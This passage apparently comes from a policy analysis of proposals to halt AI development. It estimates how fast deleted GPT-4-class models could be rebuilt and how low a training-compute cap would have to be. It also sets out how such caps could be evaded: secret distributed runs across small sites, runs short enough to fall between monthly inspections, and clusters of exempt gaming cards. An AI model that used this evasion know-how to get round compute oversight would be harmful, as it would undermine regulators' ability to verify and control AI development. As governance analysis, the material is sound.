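Some proposals to halt AI would delete existing models, and others would cap training compute. By the estimates above, a well-equipped institute would need about a year to reach GPT-4's level if models were deleted but compute was not capped. Companies would probably take less time, since Meta built OPT-175B in 78 days. Deletion would also have to be complete, because a single surviving copy of a downloadable model would end the delay.

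Deleting the strongest models would set non-corporate groups back much further than deleting GPT-4-class ones. Epoch's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6e25 FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for more than five years unless someone found a way to train an equivalent model with less compute. The companies that own large data centres could again catch up first.

Chan and colleagues argue that delay is useful because it would give governments time to develop defences, such as drugs that work against many viruses, or to adopt stricter liability rules. Their figure of 12 years might be long enough for that, but one year probably isn't, so anyone who wants deletion to last would also have to restrict chips or training.

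A compute cap would have to be very low to prevent a rebuild. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 is above that threshold, but a rebuilt model of the same ability would be well below it. To stop the plausible rebuild that needs the least compute, a cap would now have to be under 3e23 FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The cap would also have to keep falling because of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. If the compute needed drops 3-fold a year, the cap would have to be under 1e23 FLOP in late 2027.

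Enforcing such a cap would mean watching small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and have few owners, and that spreading training over many sites weakens this advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly carry out a large run together. One such site would be enough for a GPT-4-class model. With 5,000 H100s, it could perform 1e24 FLOP in six days, so monthly inspections could miss the whole run.

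The same work considers a more technical safeguard promising. Inspectors would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group but only a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not join a larger training run. This would work against models that need thousands of chips, but 128 H100s can do 1e24 FLOP in about 226 days, and a model of Olmo 3's size fits easily into their memory. Preventing a GPT-4-class rebuild would require much smaller groups, or inspectors who check what the chips are doing.

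Regulators would also have to decide which chips the rules cover. *Mechanisms to Verify* favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because few companies make chips, and it predicts that rules will exempt chips not meant for AI. Gaming cards would be an obvious candidate, yet about 2,800 current ones could do 1e24 FLOP in 90 days if their owners could keep them running and connected.
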